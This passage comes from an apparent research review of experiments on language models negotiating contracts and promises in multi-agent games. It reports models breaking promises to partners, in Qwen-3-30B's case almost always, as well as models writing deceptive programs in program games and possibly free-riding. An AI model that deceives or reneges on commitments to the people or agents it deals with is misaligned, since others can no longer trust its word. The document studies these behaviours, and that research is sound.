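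On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can reach the goal alone. On another 20 neither can, and on the remaining 40 only the red player can. A player can promise to pay for one of the other's later steps in return for the same favour, but it can refuse when the time comes. If the last tiles before the goal are all red, the red player no longer needs the blue player once it has crossed the blue tiles on its route, so it has no selfish reason to keep its promise.

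Six models each played against a copy of themselves, with instructions to be selfish. They broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, but the rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include promises that a player couldn't keep because it had run out of chips.

The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game.

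- In a *code contract*, the players agree who pays for which tiles. A language model acting as a judge turns the terms into structured data, both players confirm them, and the game makes the payments automatically. A player without enough chips to pay scores 0.
- In a *natural-language contract*, the players also agree on tiles, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge reads it at every move to decide whether the contract covers that move.
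- In a *points contract*, each player agrees to give the other some of its points if it reaches the goal. This is a side payment, and it leaves promises about individual steps unenforced.

The table gives averages over all six models and all 80 boards. The joint score is a share of the highest possible total, 140 points.

| Contract | Joint score | Both players finish | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
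| None | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |
| Code | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |

Only the code contract made a large difference to the joint score. With it, the models made 38 per cent fewer arrangements that relied on promises, but they broke about the same share of the promises they still made. In another version of the game, the players could swap chips on the spot, so they had no time to back out. The code contract then raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84.

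Pairing different models shows more clearly when a contract is worth having. On boards where neither player could finish alone, Qwen-3-30B broke 127 of its 133 promises to GPT-4.1. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 scored an average of 0 when it moved first and 3.2 when Qwen did. With a code contract, it scored 54 and 48.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and for those two models the contract lowered the combined score from at least 130 points to about 120. A binding contract can therefore hurt players that would have kept their promises anyway, perhaps because it fixes the terms before they know what they will need.

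Wyse and colleagues ran most combinations of model, board and contract only once. When they repeated the GPT-4.1 games five times, the ranking of the contracts stayed the same, but the share of natural-language games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Code against ordinary language

On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79 per cent of games with a code contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a natural-language contract. The judge's mistakes don't seem to explain the poor result with natural-language contracts. The judge approved 1,155 moves under those contracts, and the researchers found only three that the contract didn't cover, but that check couldn't reveal moves the judge wrongly rejected.

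The terms were also similar. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four tiles per game with which the two players needed help. The players had to cover the rest through further promises. They proposed 1.4 such arrangements per game under natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 under code contracts, and accepted half as many under natural-language contracts as under code contracts. When a model turned down a trade, it cited the contract as the reason 94 per cent of the time under natural-language contracts, compared with 74 per cent under code contracts.

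Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the mere existence of an agreement. A vague agreement may be worse than none if it stops the parties from noticing what they left out. A list of tiles makes gaps easier to see, but code requires the parties to foresee each step that the contract should cover. That was easier in this game than it would be in many real agreements, because the board stayed the same throughout and both players could see all of it.

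### Who gains from a contract

On the 40 boards where only the red player could finish alone, the blue player's average score rose by 68 per cent under code contracts, while the red player's didn't change significantly. The red player needed a deal less, so we might have expected it to take most of the gain. But in about half of these games, the contract assigned each player the same number of tiles.

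Points contracts were much less equal. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player stood to receive any points from the other. Points are easier to bargain over than tiles, because a player can demand more of them without planning a new route. Yet the stronger player rarely did better than it would have alone. Both players did better than they could have alone on only 6 per cent of the unequal boards with code contracts and 10 per cent with points contracts. A more capable model in the stronger position might therefore refuse to sign, and the weaker player would then lose what it gains from the contract.

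Speaking first also helped. The red player opened every negotiation and obtained about 60 per cent of the points under negotiation, even on boards where the players' positions were equal. It hadn't bound itself to anything at that stage, so this wasn't a commitment race. More information, which can reveal how badly one party needs an agreement, also helped the stronger side. When the GPT-4.1 players could see each other's positions and chips, the red player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points on the unequal boards, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

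Models also sign contracts that are bad for them. In the three-player pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed. Its results varied widely between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation, so it must have gained from the other players' payments. The group did well overall, so a group average can hide a large loss for one member.

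GPT-4 had made similar mistakes in Harvest, where it agreed to restrictions on picking apples and was then penalized for breaking them. Agents running GPT-3 and Claude turned down contracts more often and rarely had this problem, according to *Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games*, a summary by Flashbots, the company that funded the study. An operator that lets a model sign binding agreements has to consider that it may refuse good contracts as well as accept bad ones.

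### Language models that read each other's programs

Program games are another way to make cooperation depend on what others will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior and identify its kind of strategy. They also had pairs of models write programs to play repeated games in which each side could see the other's code, and examined which programs would succeed in an evolving population.

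Some of the resulting programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. The deceptive programs are a particular concern because a language model can misread another program's code.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner as the first to use language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. They relied mostly on prompting and the models' existing ability to reason, while the later paper optimises programs using written feedback. Tewolde and colleagues leave program games to future research, so their comparison doesn't show whether the same models would cooperate more if they could read each other's code than if they could sign a contract.

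### How many parties the experiments had

The experiments with language models all used small groups.

| Study | Parties in each game | How they could bind themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 2 in the dilemma, 4 in Harvest, 5 in the pool | Contracts |
| *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* | 2, with evolving populations | Published programs |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 2 in three games, 3 in the pool | Contracts and mediators |
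| Wyse and colleagues | 2 | Contracts |

None of these studies varied the number of parties while keeping the game and the type of agreement the same. Yan and colleagues changed the game each time they changed the group size. The closest comparison is between the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player pool, but it adds only one player, and the two games had different descriptions. Claims about how group size affects binding agreements among language models therefore rest mainly on theory. A direct test could run the same pool with three, five and ten agents, keep the multiplier fixed, and let any group of agents sign a contract without the rest.

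Newer models have since replaced the ones in all of these studies. In the results from Tewolde and colleagues, the oldest model, GPT-4o, was the most cooperative without a mechanism and among the least able to use one. If that pattern continues, newer models will be better at finding and accepting good agreements, but also more likely to free-ride when an agreement allows it.
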